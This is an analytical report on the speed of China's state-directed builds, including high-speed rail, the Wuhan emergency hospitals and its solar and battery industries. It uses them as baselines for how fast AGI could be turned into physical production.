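# How fast China built its railways, solar and battery industries, shipyards and emergency hospitals, and what that says about mobilization after AGI

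## How China directs large builds and how their speed is measured

Forecasters use China's large construction and manufacturing programs of the past two decades to estimate how quickly the country could turn artificial general intelligence (AGI) into physical output, such as factories, robots, power plants, ships and weapons. AGI means AI able to do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. It would speed up design and paperwork, but it would not by itself clear a site, pour concrete or get a new production line past its first months of faulty parts. No economy has yet done those things with AGI's help, so forecasters use the fastest large builds that ordinary people and institutions have managed as a baseline.

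This report's argument is based mainly on five builds. From the mid-2000s, China's railway authority built the world's largest high-speed rail network. In early 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Wuhan built two emergency hospitals, each in under two weeks. Chinese companies came to make most of the world's solar panels. Chinese battery makers, some of which started with cellphone batteries, reached a similar position in cells for electric cars. China's shipyards, some state-owned and some private, now account for more than half of the world's merchant shipbuilding output.

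### Plans and the officials who carry them out

China has drawn up five-year plans since 1953, and the fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030. The Communist Party's Central Committee recommends priorities, the State Council (the cabinet) drafts the plan, and the National People's Congress (the legislature) approves it. In March 2026 the legislature wrote this sequence into a National Development Planning Law, along with mid-term and final evaluations of each plan (Xinhua, *China adopts law on national development planning*, 2026). The law took effect the day it was passed (Caixin, *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning*, 2026).

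Drafting a five-year plan takes at least two years. Ma (2026), in *The Xi Doctrine Zeros in on “High-Quality Development” for China’s Economic Future*, compares the process to a large corporation's planning cycle: once the plan is out, the leadership tries to avoid major corrections, and every level of government has to work within it, with some room for local conditions. The plans contain few numerical targets. The current one names 109 major projects but sets only 20 quantified indicators, eight of them binding (Awan, 2026, *China approves 2026–2030 blueprint to drive next phase of modernization*).

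Plans for particular industries and technologies often run longer. A science and technology plan of 2006 ran to 2020 and launched 16 large projects in fields such as semiconductors and nuclear power. Made in China 2025, launched in 2015, set targets for market share and domestic production in ten sectors, including electric vehicles, rail equipment and high-tech ships. Cities also write sector plans. Shanghai's regulations on development planning require these to follow the city's overall plan (Shanghai Municipality, 2025).

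China's national plans have not always worked. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the research organization RAND, judge the ten-year plan of 1978 largely ineffective and find that the five-year plans of the 1980s and 1990s struggled to keep pace with market-driven growth. The 2006 plan also disappointed at first. Six years in, a Chinese vice premier called the country's capacity for homegrown innovation weak, according to *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*, by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress.

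The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's main planning agency. Beijing created it in 2003 by merging two older economic commissions. The translators' introduction to the NDRC's *National Development and Reform Commission Budget (2017)* lists among the agency's powers the drafting of national plans, macroeconomic policy and the prices of certain commodities. Local governments have their own planning agencies. The Chongqing Municipal Government, for instance, has one agency review major projects, arrange construction funds and plan where major construction goes.

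DiPippo and colleagues point out that local development and reform commissions answer mainly to their local governments. The chain of command from national plan to building site is therefore looser than it looks from outside. The 2026 law places local and sector plans under the national one, but the consultancy China Policy, in *Two Sessions* (2026), finds that the links between plans and budgets are underdeveloped and the penalties for unauthorized changes are too vague to be effective.

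Career incentives fill part of this gap. The national government announces a growth target each March, provinces typically set theirs higher, and cities often set theirs higher still. Chang, Wang and Xiong, whose research the Stanford center SCCEI summarizes in *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, found that after 2010, a province that missed its target by one percentage point raised infrastructure investment by about 0.4% of provincial GDP. Cities that missed their targets sold more land and borrowed more.

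Researchers disagree about whether economic growth wins officials promotions. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, found that provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted when their economies did well. Su and Tao, in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, studied provincial officials from 1978 to 2020 and found no such effect, but found that work ties with central leaders helped. They add that appraisals of officials rest on subjective ratings by colleagues and superiors and have no formal link to promotion. DiPippo and colleagues still regard growth as the main driver of promotion. The dispute matters less for the speed of building than it might seem, because the investment figures show that local governments respond to a missed target by building, whatever their officials' motives.

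That incentive may be weakening. *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets* (Chen 2026) reports that the Party began a five-month campaign in February 2026 against vanity projects and the pursuit of headline growth. Ma thinks a 25-year expansion of capacity, during which China produced its bullet trains and electric vehicles, is probably beginning to end. Anyone who projects the old pace forward is assuming that officials will still want it.

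### Land, credit and state-owned firms

All land in China belongs to the state or to rural collectives, and companies and households hold rights to use it, according to the legal website China Justice Observer. The *Land Administration Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2019)* allows the state to expropriate land in the public interest if it pays appropriate compensation. A government that wants a rail corridor therefore has no private landowner to buy out, but it still has to deal with the people who live on the land or farm it.

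Local governments also subsidize manufacturers with cheap land. IMF researchers compared about 1.6 million land transactions from 2010 to 2023 and found that manufacturers paid roughly two-thirds less than other buyers did for plots within a kilometer at around the same time. DiPippo and colleagues explain that cities accept the low price partly because a working factory brings in tax revenue.

Much of this land lies in development zones, which are modeled on the special economic zones of 1980, where China relaxed economic rules and first courted foreign investors. By 2018 a government audit had counted 2,543 zones, most of them created by provinces, according to *Location Is Everything*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Of 110 industrial parks that MIT researchers examined, 70% were associated with higher productivity in the surrounding area, while the rest had no such effect or a slightly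 negative one. Parks that officials had picked for political reasons yielded smaller economic benefits.

Banks, the largest of them state-owned, supply most outside finance, and Beijing can steer their lending toward sectors it favors. Local governments add their own borrowing, much of it outside the official budget. State-owned enterprises do the work where scale and security matter more than profit, chiefly in energy, transport, telecommunications and defense. This role makes them less efficient. DiPippo and colleagues cite World Bank research that puts their return on assets in manufacturing nearly nine percentage points below that of private firms.

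### Two kinds of state direction

People call both the railways and the solar industry "state-directed", but the state did very different things in each.

High-speed rail in China effectively has one buyer. The national railway authority, a ministry until 2013 and a state-owned company since, plans the lines and hires state-owned contractors to build them. A single buyer can standardize designs, order trains in bulk and move experienced crews from a finished line to the next, but it can also repeat a mistake across the whole network.

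China's solar panel and battery industries have no single builder. Beijing named them as priorities, and private firms built the factories, including LONGi, JinkoSolar and Trina in solar and CATL and BYD in batteries. Provinces and cities competed to host these firms by offering cheap land, tax breaks and ready-built infrastructure. Because they all wanted the same fashionable industries, they financed far more duplication than a single planner would have chosen. Xi Jinping complained about this in 2025, asking whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles.

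China spends heavily on industrial policy, though nobody knows exactly how much. DiPippo and colleagues report one estimate that it spent at least 1.7% of GDP in 2019, compared with 0.39% in the United States. They also report an IMF estimate of about 4% for China in 2023. The IMF figure is higher mainly because the IMF puts a market value on cheap credit and land and assumes that unlisted firms receive support at the same rate as listed ones, which may overstate the total.

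Chinese officials call the resulting price wars and copycat production "involution". USCC also sees this competition as a source of strength, because the surviving firms have had to cut costs so far that they usually compete well abroad. The two views are compatible, since a system can waste a great deal of money and still produce a fast-growing industry, as long as someone keeps funding the firms that lose money.

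A forecaster can use this distinction to choose the right precedent. If Beijing ordered a fixed number of robot factories from one state company, rail would be the closer comparison. Solar would be closer if Beijing declared robots a priority and left cities and firms to compete, and the pace would then depend on how many firms entered and how long their backers tolerated losses. It is common for an industry to combine the two approaches. In electric vehicles, state-backed companies tend to build the grid and parts of the charging network, while private firms lead in making the cars.

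### The stages of a build

Claims about speed often differ because people measure between different start and end points. Lead time runs from the first official commitment to a project or industry until construction starts. Construction time runs from ground-breaking to first service or first product, and ramp-up time runs from first product to full planned output. Decision-to-output time is the sum of all three.

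Take an invented battery factory:

| Stage | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | The city announces the project, assembles the land and issues permits; the firm arranges loans and orders machines | 38 |
| Construction time | Contractors build the plant and the firm makes its first battery cell | 10 |
| Ramp-up time | Engineers reduce the share of faulty cells and bring every line up to full output | 24 |
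| Decision-to-output time | | 72 |

The mayor can truthfully say this battery factory took ten months, but a carmaker that needed its full supply of batteries had to wait six years from the announcement.

To estimate how much time AGI could save, forecasters need to know how long each stage of a project takes. If better planning and robots halved the ten months of construction, the total would fall from 72 months to 67, a saving of 7%. Halving the lead time would save 19 months.

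Suppose the firm then builds an identical plant next door. It already has the land, the power connection, the drawings and a trained workforce, so lead time drops to six months and ramp-up to eight. Construction still takes ten months, but the second factory reaches full output in 24 months instead of 72. Much of what looks like building speed in a mature program may be preparation finished earlier. For a whole industry, build time is counted from the first official commitment to it, which can come years before any particular plant.

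### Doubling time

An industry consists of many overlapping projects, and its growth needs a different measure. Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If a quantity grows steadily from Q0 to Q1 over a period t, its doubling time T satisfies Q1 = Q0 × 2^(t/T). Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives:

T = t × ln 2 / ln(Q1/Q0)

An industry that goes from 10 units a year to 80 in six years has doubled three times, and the formula gives a doubling time of 6 × 0.693 / 2.079, or two years. This average can hide a slowdown. If output rose from 10 to 40 in the first two years and from 40 to 80 in the next four, the doubling time lengthened from one year to four. Young industries often have very short doubling times simply because they start small. An industry with one factory needs only one more to double, while an industry with 100 needs another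 100.

A doubling time also depends on whether it measures yearly output or accumulated stock. If a country with no solar panels starts installing 10 gigawatts of them every year, its yearly output does not grow and so has no doubling time. Its stock of panels still reaches 10 gigawatts after one year, 20 after two, 40 after four and 80 after eight. Someone who looked only at the stock would see it double in the second year and might conclude that the industry was booming. The total length of a rail network can mislead in the same way, since it keeps rising even while crews lay less track each year.

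Short doubling times can go together with long decision-to-output times. Suppose firms start twice as many factories each year as the year before, and each factory takes six years from decision to full output. The number of factories reaching full output then also doubles every year, but six years behind the decisions. Growth in any year therefore reflects choices that officials and firms made long before, and a new order to expand takes just as long to raise output. The exception is a surge, a sudden rise in output from redirecting existing people, stocks and plant.

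## Lead time and construction time in high-speed rail

Chinese crews built the 1,318 km high-speed line between Beijing and Shanghai in 38 months, counting from the ground-breaking in April 2008 (Railway Technology). The Ministry of Railways had proposed the line in 1990, so the stage before ground-breaking lasted more than five times as long as construction.

### The Beijing–Shanghai line

A chronology in Beijing Review (2011) dates each step of the Beijing-Shanghai line up to the trial runs of May 2011. The line opened to passengers on June 30, 2011, according to Progressive Railroading's *China launches Beijing-to-Shanghai high-speed line* (2011).

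| Period | What happened | Years |
|---|---|---|
| December 1990 to December 1994 | The ministry proposes the line; the State Council approves a feasibility study | 4.0 |
| December 1994 to September 2003 | Studies, postponements and the dispute over train technology | 8.8 |
| September 2003 to February 2006 | Consultation with foreign experts; the State Council approves construction | 2.4 |
| February 2006 to April 2008 | Final feasibility report; the government sets up a company to own the line | 2.2 |
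| April 2008 to June 2011 | Construction and testing | 3.2 |
| Total | | 20.6 |

Construction made up about 16% of the total time since the ministry's proposal. But a ministry's proposal is a weak commitment, and the State Council did not approve construction until February 2006. The line took 5.4 years from that date, about 60% of which was construction. The longer count is the better guide when a country has never used a technology and its leaders still disagree about it, while the shorter one applies when leaders have already chosen the technology and found the money.

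Disagreement delayed the project for much of the 1990s. The ministry had hoped to start building in 1995 and finish before 2000. *Planning Like a State* (Yan, 2020), a doctoral thesis on China's railways, describes two debates that prevented this. In the first, which was mainly about money, a former chief engineer of the Shanghai railway bureau argued that electrifying the existing line would provide enough capacity for 2.2 billion yuan, while a new line could cost 52.3 billion. Vice Premier Zhu Rongji postponed the project in 1995.

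The second debate was about magnetic levitation, or maglev, which uses magnets to hold a train above its track. Zhu, by then premier, asked in 1998 whether the new line could use it. The ministry objected that maglev trains could not run on the rest of the network and that no country had used them on a large scale. Most experts at a government conference in 1999 agreed. The State Council nevertheless compromised in 2000 by approving a short maglev line in Shanghai and delaying the Beijing–Shanghai project again.

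The Shanghai maglev opened in 2002. It worked but was very expensive (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019, *China's High-Speed Rail Development*, a World Bank study). By 2003 the State Council preferred conventional track as cheaper and more practical (Xin, 2011, *Fast forward*).

While it waited, the ministry ran six campaigns between 1997 and 2007 to raise speeds on existing lines, and the last introduced trains that could reach 250 km/h. It also opened two stretches of high-speed line in 2003 and 2006, more than 500 km in all, and used them to test track, power supply and signals.

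It is hard to say how much of the 17 years China could have saved. Our China Story attributes the wait to a lack of economic development and passenger demand, which no planning agency could have fixed quickly. Yan emphasizes politics. The ministry wanted the line throughout the 1990s but never got firm backing from the top leaders, whereas those who took office in 2002 and 2003 soon approved a whole network. Both explanations are probably partly right. A more determined government could have ended the maglev debate sooner, but it would have been building in a poorer country with less experience of fast trains.

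Construction time, by contrast, hardly depended on the length of the line. China's first 350 km/h railway, the 120 km line from Beijing to Tianjin, took 37 months to build, from July 2005 to August 2008, according to the dates in TunnelTalk's *High-speed railway development in China* (2011). The Beijing–Shanghai line was 11 times as long and took one month more. Contractors can work on many sections of a railway at once if they have enough people and machines, and this project had more than 130,000 workers and engineers. They finished laying track after 31 months. Tests and trial runs took up most of the remaining seven months, and the line opened a year ahead of schedule.

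New high-speed lines opened below full output. The Beijing–Tianjin line ran 47 pairs of trains a day at first and 100 about ten years later. The Zhengzhou–Xi'an line had no connection to other high-speed lines until 2012, and its passenger numbers rose by 43% once it joined the Beijing–Guangzhou line. How quickly a line reaches full output therefore depends partly on when neighboring lines open.

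### From one line to a network

The State Council approved the Medium- and Long-Term Railway Plan in 2004. It called for 12,000 km of high-speed line by 2020, in four north–south and four east–west corridors. Most of these ran alongside existing lines that were full or nearly full. Planners wanted to move long-distance passengers onto the new track so that the old track could carry more freight.

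Planners have revised the plan upward twice. In 2008 they raised the 2020 target to 16,000 km. Provinces were eager to invest, and Beijing wanted to support the economy during the global financial crisis. In 2016 they raised it again, to 30,000 km by 2020 and 38,000 km by 2025, and doubled the number of corridors. China had passed the first two targets by the end of 2015, when the network was 19,000 km long, according to Yan. It passed 30,000 km in 2019.

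Outside forecasts from the boom years were less accurate. In a World Bank (2010) report, consultants predicted 13,000 km of high-speed line by 2012. The network had reached only about 10,000 km at the end of 2013, according to the World Bank's *High-Speed Railways in China* (2016). Yan gives 13,000 km for 2013, perhaps because the two sources define high-speed lines differently.

The table below uses the World Bank's totals for 2013 and 2017. The 2019 figure adds the openings Yan lists for 2018 and 2019, and the later figures are official totals and targets. The starting stock in the first row is the 500 km of test lines.

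| Period | Network at end of period (km) | Average opened per year (km) | Doubling time of the stock (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | about 10,000 | 1,600 | 1.4 |
| 2014–2017 | 25,162 | 3,800 | 3.0 |
| 2018–2019 | about 34,700 | 4,800 | 4.3 |
| 2020–2025 | more than 50,000 | 2,500 | 11 |
| 2026–2030 (planned) | about 60,000 | 2,000 | 19 |

Yearly openings roughly tripled between the first period and 2018–2019, then fell by almost half. The network's doubling time lengthened throughout, even while yearly openings were rising. If Yan's figure for 2013 is correct, openings in 2014–2017 averaged about 3,000 km a year and the doubling time was 4.2 years, but yearly openings still rose and later fell.

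The length of high-speed line opened each year also varies more than the spending behind it. In Yan's figures, national railway investment was almost flat from 2016 to 2019, at 801 to 803 billion yuan a year, while annual high-speed openings rose from 1,903 km to 5,474 km. Lines that open in a given year reflect several earlier years of spending, so openings can jump even when a building program is steady. A forecaster who took 2019 as the normal pace would overestimate how much line that level of spending could open every year.

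China's high-speed rail network now looks mature. It had more than 50,000 km of line at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China adds 1,625 km of new rail lines* (2026). In November 2026 the NDRC said that China would build about 10,000 km more by 2030, according to Global Times' *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology, expand network in 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The target for 2035 is 70,000 km, which implies building about 2,000 km a year both before and after 2030.

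The national railway company opened 1,625 km of new line of all kinds in the first nine months of 2026. Only 355 km opened in the first half of the year, according to Xinhua's *China's railway fixed-asset investment up 2.1 pct in first half* (2026). Four high-speed sections opened on September 28.

The slower pace probably reflects how much more track China wants. The busiest corridors already have their lines, and the railway has large debts, though railway investment was still growing slightly in 2026. The slowdown is not evidence that Chinese crews now take longer to build a line, and it doesn't show how fast China could build if it wanted more track.

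### Why construction went quickly

In a paper that the World Bank (2012) summarizes, World Bank staff and consultants give three main causes of the program's speed. A single organization held the responsibility, the power and the money. It had strong technical staff and procedures. Because it was building many similar lines at once, it could standardize them and buy in bulk.

The Ministry of Railways both ran and regulated the railways. It built most high-speed lines through joint ventures with provincial governments, which often paid for their share with land. This gave provinces a stake in the project and a reason to clear the route. Half of a typical line's funding came from the partners and half from borrowing.

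Concentrated power cannot be the whole explanation, because the ministry also had a great deal of it in the 1990s. It could not start the Beijing–Shanghai line then because the State Council withheld approval and the ministry was short of money. That changed after 2003, when the country's leaders decided to pay for a network.

The ministry's design capacity shortened the lead time for later lines. The Hindu, citing the World Bank's paper, reports that the government ran six railway design institutes with about 4,000 employees each. They could finish a feasibility study in six to 12 months, while most countries needed up to two years to commission and complete one. The same institute usually worked on a line from survey and design through construction, so no new team had to learn the route halfway through.

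In their 2019 study, Lawrence and colleagues found that Chinese lines by then usually took less than a year to go from the start of the main feasibility study to the start of construction. That is far shorter than the 17 years for Beijing–Shanghai, but it is measured from a much later stage. When the main feasibility study begins, a line is already in the national plan, and planners settled the choice between maglev and conventional track long ago.

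Standard designs saved time on site. For a 350 km/h line, China's technical code fixes the distance between the two tracks at five meters and normally requires curves with a radius of at least seven kilometers. The track rests on concrete slabs instead of loose stone, and long stretches run on viaducts, which keep people and animals off the track and take up less farmland than an embankment. Contractors cast the viaduct beams in mobile plants and haul them into place with special vehicles.

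Such equipment is expensive, and a contractor with one line to build might never earn back its cost. Chinese contractors could count on many lines because planners rarely canceled approved projects and their revisions of the national plan only added work. Firms therefore bought the machines and spread the cost over several projects.

The people in charge of a project usually stayed until it was finished. At one construction company, a project manager could earn a bonus of up to 150% of basic salary, depending on safety, quality and finishing on time.

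These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them has limits. The World Bank helped finance about 2,600 km of high-speed line in China, and the 2019 study builds on a report by a Chinese railway design institute. The researchers also started from a program that had succeeded, so they can describe its advantages but cannot show which ones it needed.

### Cost per kilometer

China also built cheaply. Lawrence and colleagues put the average cost per kilometer, in 2017 prices, at 139 million yuan ($20.6 million) for a 350 km/h line and $16.9 million for a 250 km/h line. Citing a 2018 report by the European Court of Auditors, they judged these costs to be at least 40% lower than Europe's. The costs of individual Chinese lines with the same design speed varied by up to 100%, depending on terrain and the cost of acquiring land and demolishing buildings. The Beijing–Shanghai line was one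 of the more expensive ones, with a total investment of 220.94 billion yuan, or about 168 million yuan per kilometer.

Estimates from the late 2010s put the cost of California's planned line between Los Angeles and San Francisco at $63.2 billion to $98.1 billion for roughly 800 km, or about $80 million to $120 million per kilometer. That is four to six times the Chinese average. The comparison is rough because the California figures are forecasts for an unfinished project and may not cover the same items as the Chinese figure.

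Lower wages explain part of the cost difference, but Lawrence and colleagues attribute more of it to standard designs and a steady flow of projects. If they are right, another country would have to commit to a long series of lines before it could get Chinese prices, and copying the designs for a single line would not be enough.

### Buying and absorbing foreign trains

Chinese factories had built several fast trains of their own by the early 2000s. The most advanced, the China Star, reached 321.5 km/h in a test, but Xin reports that it was unreliable above 200 km/h. In 2003 the State Council decided to import foreign technology.

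The ministry ran the 2004 purchase as the only buyer. Its rules allowed bids only from Chinese firms that had mature technology for 200 km/h trains. No Chinese firm had it, so each one needed a foreign partner that would hand over its designs. The ministry also barred Chinese factories from negotiating with foreign companies on their own, and threatened to stop buying from any factory that did.

It ordered seven packages of 20 trains each. In each package, according to Yan, the foreign partner built one train abroad, a Chinese factory assembled two, and the other 17 were to be made in China. The factory could study a finished train and practice assembling one before making its own. A Japanese group led by Kawasaki won three packages with its Chinese partner, and Alstom of France won another three. A joint venture of Canada's Bombardier won the seventh.

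Siemens lost because it would not lower its price from 350 million yuan per train to the 250 million the ministry had offered. The ministry preferred Siemens's technology but could turn the company down because it had Alstom as an alternative. Siemens came back in 2005, accepted the lower price and won the order for 300 km/h trains.

The ministry then stopped making bulk purchases from abroad. It divided high-speed technology into nine fields, such as braking, traction and bogies (the wheeled frames under the cars), and set up a project team for each. Train factories organized their assembly lines around the same nine fields. Universities ran simulations and tested prototypes, and the ministry paid for the research.

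By April 2007, trains based on the imported designs were already running at up to 250 km/h. In December 2010 a CRH380A, a Chinese model developed from the imports, reached 486.1 km/h on a trial run. By 2019 Chinese high-speed trains cost a third to a half as much as foreign ones.

In 2005 more than 50 members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering asked the government to stop the transfers and develop domestic trains instead. Importing was almost certainly faster, given the China Star's problems, but it was possible only because foreign companies had already developed reliable trains and were competing to sell them. A country that wanted a machine nobody had built would have to do that development itself, so the six years from the first contracts to the CRH380A's record would be a poor guide to how long it would take.

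### The Wenzhou collision

On July 23, 2011, three weeks after the Beijing–Shanghai line opened, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, on China's east coast. The crash killed 40 people and injured 177, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011). The line was slower than the Beijing–Shanghai line, and the moving train was traveling at only 99 km/h.

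Lightning had struck trackside signal equipment and blown its fuses. A broken railway signal should stop trains, but this one falsely showed green, and the track appeared empty to the control center when a train was standing on it. A station technician had noticed three faulty signals nearby but missed this one, according to Railway Gazette's report on the official inquiry.

The inquiry published its findings in December 2011. According to Han (2012), it blamed serious design flaws in the train control system, inadequate safety procedures and a poor response to the equipment failure. It held 54 officials responsible, including Liu Zhijun, the former railway minister who had driven the expansion. Beijing had already dismissed him that February over corruption.

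These findings suggest that the program was moving too fast for its safety checks, since proper testing should have caught a signal that could show green when it failed. They do not prove that haste caused the crash, because slow programs can also have poor design and careless supervision. Still, the World Bank's 2012 paper mostly praised the program but also warned that tight deadlines carry risks.

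The government reacted by suspending approvals for new lines and reducing train speeds. The limit fell from 350 km/h to 300 on the fastest lines, and from 250 to 200 on many others. Railway investment fell from 744 billion yuan in 2010 to 592 billion in 2011, according to the main text of Yan's thesis, or to 534 billion, according to a footnote. The drop was therefore between about 20% and 28%.

The crash was only one reason for the slowdown. Liu's successor, Sheng Guangzu, was more cautious about the network, and trains on the Beijing–Shanghai line, which was designed for 350 km/h, were already running at 300 when it opened. Construction picked up again in 2014. Forecasters should allow for such interruptions.

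No crash on China's high-speed network since Wenzhou has killed nearly as many people. Censorship makes minor incidents difficult to count, but a collision of that size would be hard to hide. The network carried more than seven billion passengers in its first ten years, or about 175 million trips for each death at Wenzhou.

The railway now runs a test train down each line every morning before the first passengers travel, and an inspection train checks the track every ten days. The lines also close for four hours each night for maintenance, which limits how many sleeper trains the high-speed network can run.

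## Surge from existing resources in the Wuhan emergency hospitals

Wuhan's city government ordered Huoshenshan, the first of its two emergency hospitals, on January 23, 2020, and the first patients arrived 11 days later. It decided to build the second, Leishenshan, on January 25 and opened it 14 days later. The hospitals' builders had about a day to prepare, whereas railway planners had spent years preparing before their crews could build quickly. The hospitals still went up fast because China already had a suitable design, factories that made box-shaped rooms, and thousands of construction workers within reach.

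According to Xinhua (2020), severely ill patients in Wuhan waited an average of 9.82 days for a hospital bed at the worst point.

### From order to first patients

*Strategic management and risk control of emergency hospital construction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers Huoshenshan from the order to the handover. *Modular composite building in urgent emergency engineering projects* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) does the same for Leishenshan. The table combines their dates with press reports and a study of Huoshenshan's wastewater system, *Emergency Management of Medical Wastewater in Hospitals Specializing in Infectious Diseases* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2021).

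| Date (2020) | Huoshenshan | Leishenshan |
|---|---|---|
| January 23 | City orders the hospital; designers receive the 2003 drawings; site work starts at 10 p.m. | |
| January 24 | Heavy machines arrive before dawn | |
| January 25 | Crews level the site | City decides to build a second hospital |
| January 26 | Leveling continues | Construction starts |
| January 27 | Leveling ends; first box units go up | Leveling ends; crews dig trenches for pipes |
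| January 28 | Steel structure of a ward block goes up | Crews start laying a waterproof membrane and building staff housing |
| January 29 | Crews finish the membrane by noon | Work on foundations and power supply continues |
| February 1 | Medical support systems are in place | Foundations are complete; 60% of box units are in place |
| February 2 | City hands the hospital to the army | Installation continues |
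| February 3 | First patients arrive | |
| February 6 | | Hospital passes inspection; phased handover begins |
| February 8 | | First patients arrive |
| February 20 | | Hospital is fully operational |

Huoshenshan had 1,000 beds and 33,900 square meters of floor space. At its peak, more than 5,000 workers and 1,000 managers were on site, according to ENR's *Crews complete Wuhan hospital in 10 days*. Leishenshan had 79,900 square meters and a planned 1,500 or 1,600 beds. On February 4 it had 7,906 workers, 1,025 supervisors and 1,491 machines. *Ultra-rapid delivery of specialty field hospitals to combat COVID-19* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2020) puts the busiest day at more than 15,000 workers.

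Sources differ on whether the hospitals took ten or 12 days, mostly because they count different intervals. Huoshenshan took ten days from the order to the handover, or nine counting from January 24. For Leishenshan, Xinhua's *Wuhan's second SARS treatment-model hospital starts delivery* (2020) counts ten days from January 27 to the inspection on February 6. Chen and colleagues count from January 26 and include both end dates, which makes 12.

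Both counts stop before the hospital was in full use. It became completely operational on February 20, according to Bailiss's article *Leishenshan Hospital* for Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers. Leishenshan therefore had a lead time of one day, a construction time of 13 days and a ramp-up time of 12 days, or 26 days in all.

Neither hospital was finished when state media said it was. According to Construction Dive (2020), a Wall Street Journal reporter visited both sites that week and saw crews still building at the rear of Huoshenshan after it had opened. At Leishenshan on February 5, the reporter found that workers had just finished the foundation, but China Daily (2020) reported that all 3,300 ward units were already in place. The reporter may have seen a different part of the site, because crews were still working on several support buildings. State media livestreamed the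 construction, so there is little doubt that most of each hospital went up within two weeks.

### What China already had

In 2003, during the SARS epidemic, Beijing built the Xiaotangshan hospital in seven days. It had 1,000 beds and treated one-seventh of China's SARS patients, according to *Medical resources and coronavirus disease (COVID-19) mortality rate*. When Wuhan ordered the Huoshenshan hospital, the company that had designed Xiaotangshan sent its drawings and reassembled the design team under its chief architect, Huang Xiqiu, then 79 (Han, in *小汤山医院设计师-没想到图纸再用-希望武汉新医院效果更好*). The Wuhan designers adapted the plan to their sites but at Leishenshan kept Xiaotangshan's fishbone layout, in which wards branch off a central corridor and staff and patients use separate passages.

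The hospitals were also built from prefabricated modular housing, which Chinese builders commonly use and factories could quickly turn into wards. The contractor bought units from whichever manufacturers could deliver soonest, according to ENR's *Ultrafast-Track Wuhan Hospitals Accept First Patients, But More Beds Needed*.

The authorities moved 1,400 workers from five other construction projects in Wuhan to start leveling Huoshenshan's site. Labor contractors had to find many of the other workers at home because of the Lunar New Year holiday. One manager took a bus around nearby towns and villages to pick workers up.

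The main contractor was a subsidiary of the state-owned China State Construction Engineering Corporation, and many other large participants were also state-owned. ENR reports that this let them avoid the usual permit delays and begin work with little or no contract negotiation, even though the project had hundreds of suppliers and subcontractors. The local power company and telecommunications firms connected Huoshenshan while crews were still finishing it.

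Leishenshan also had a convenient site, a disused parking lot from the 2019 Military World Games. Its concrete slab was 30 centimeters thick and could carry the light ward units directly. The site already had roads and utilities, and the builders turned the athletes' canteen into part of the staff quarters.

Huoshenshan's site was much worse, with a pond, a hill and height differences of up to ten meters. Crews moved about 150,000 cubic meters of earth and rerouted gas lines. They finished leveling in about three days, although Zhu and colleagues estimate that the job would normally take at least one or two months. This part of the speed came from putting a great many people and machines on one site and working around the clock, not from existing designs and products.

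People cannot work at this pace for long. Engineers at Huoshenshan installed 200 ventilators in three days instead of the usual seven, according to Xinmin Weekly (2020). They worked from nine in the morning until five the next morning, then slept in their cars until the next shift.

### Designing around the available rooms

Architects normally settle what a hospital needs before the contractor orders parts. Leishenshan's designers started without a fixed floor area, specifications or clear functional requirements, according to the Architectural Society of China (2020). They agreed on a basic layout within 12 hours, and construction began on the second day. They had largely finished the drawings after 60 hours, then stayed on site and revised them as work went on.

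Factories were already making boxes six meters long, 2.9 meters high and either two or three meters wide, so the designers planned the wards and their rooms around those two sizes. At Huoshenshan, the contractor kept changing the drawings to fit whatever units and materials it could get.

Intensive care and some other medical areas needed wider spaces than the boxes allowed, in places up to 18 meters across. Leishenshan's designers used steel frames for these areas, with only five types of structural part, which made the frames faster to produce.

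Box units also let crews work in parallel. In a conventional building, workers usually have to finish the structure before installing pipes and interiors. At Leishenshan, the contractor divided the site into five zones. Some crews prepared the ground while others assembled rooms nearby, including their small pipes. Cranes then lifted the rooms into place.

Chen and colleagues give much of the credit to building information modeling, a shared digital model of the building and the construction schedule, and so do Luo and colleagues. Luo's team may have overrated it, because they relied partly on interviews with five employees of the designer and the main contractor, all of whom had overseen or used the system.

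Zhao and He (2023), in *Analysis of factors affecting the construction duration*, compared 30 Chinese emergency medical facilities and looked for conditions that the fastest projects shared. Simple construction came closest to being a necessary condition, scoring 0.86 out of 1, while information technology scored only 0.46. The software probably helped, but it seems to have mattered less than choosing a building that was easy to build. Better design tools could not have saved much more time in Wuhan, because the drawings hardly delayed construction.

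### Patients and beds

Leishenshan treated 2,011 patients in 67 days, and 2.3% of them died, according to *The health and economic impact of constructing temporary field hospitals* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2021). About a fifth of the patients had severe or critical disease when they arrived. The hospital had 1,396 usable beds, somewhat fewer than planned, and occupancy peaked at 89%.

The hospital was built faster than it was staffed. It had only 143 health workers on its first day. Medical teams then came from all over China, and the hospital opened more beds as they joined. Staff numbers peaked at 3,214 on the 38th day, about a week after patient numbers peaked at 1,240. Huoshenshan avoided some of this delay because the armed forces assigned 1,400 medical staff to it from the start.

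Estimates of the cost differ widely. Cai and colleagues estimate that Leishenshan cost about 807,000 yuan ($115,000) per patient, more than 90% of which went to building and equipping the hospital, which they assume cost 1.5 billion yuan. ENR gives a figure of only 300 million yuan for both hospitals together, perhaps because it excludes medical equipment.

The two hospitals closed in mid-April 2020. Officials kept them in reserve with their equipment for a time, according to Michigan Public's *Whatever Happened To ... The Instant Hospitals Built For COVID-19 Patients In Wuhan?*. Leishenshan has since been out of use, and Bailiss judges that its lightweight rooms were not durable enough for long-term service. It is therefore misleading to compare its 12-day construction with the three to five years a permanent hospital of the same size would take.

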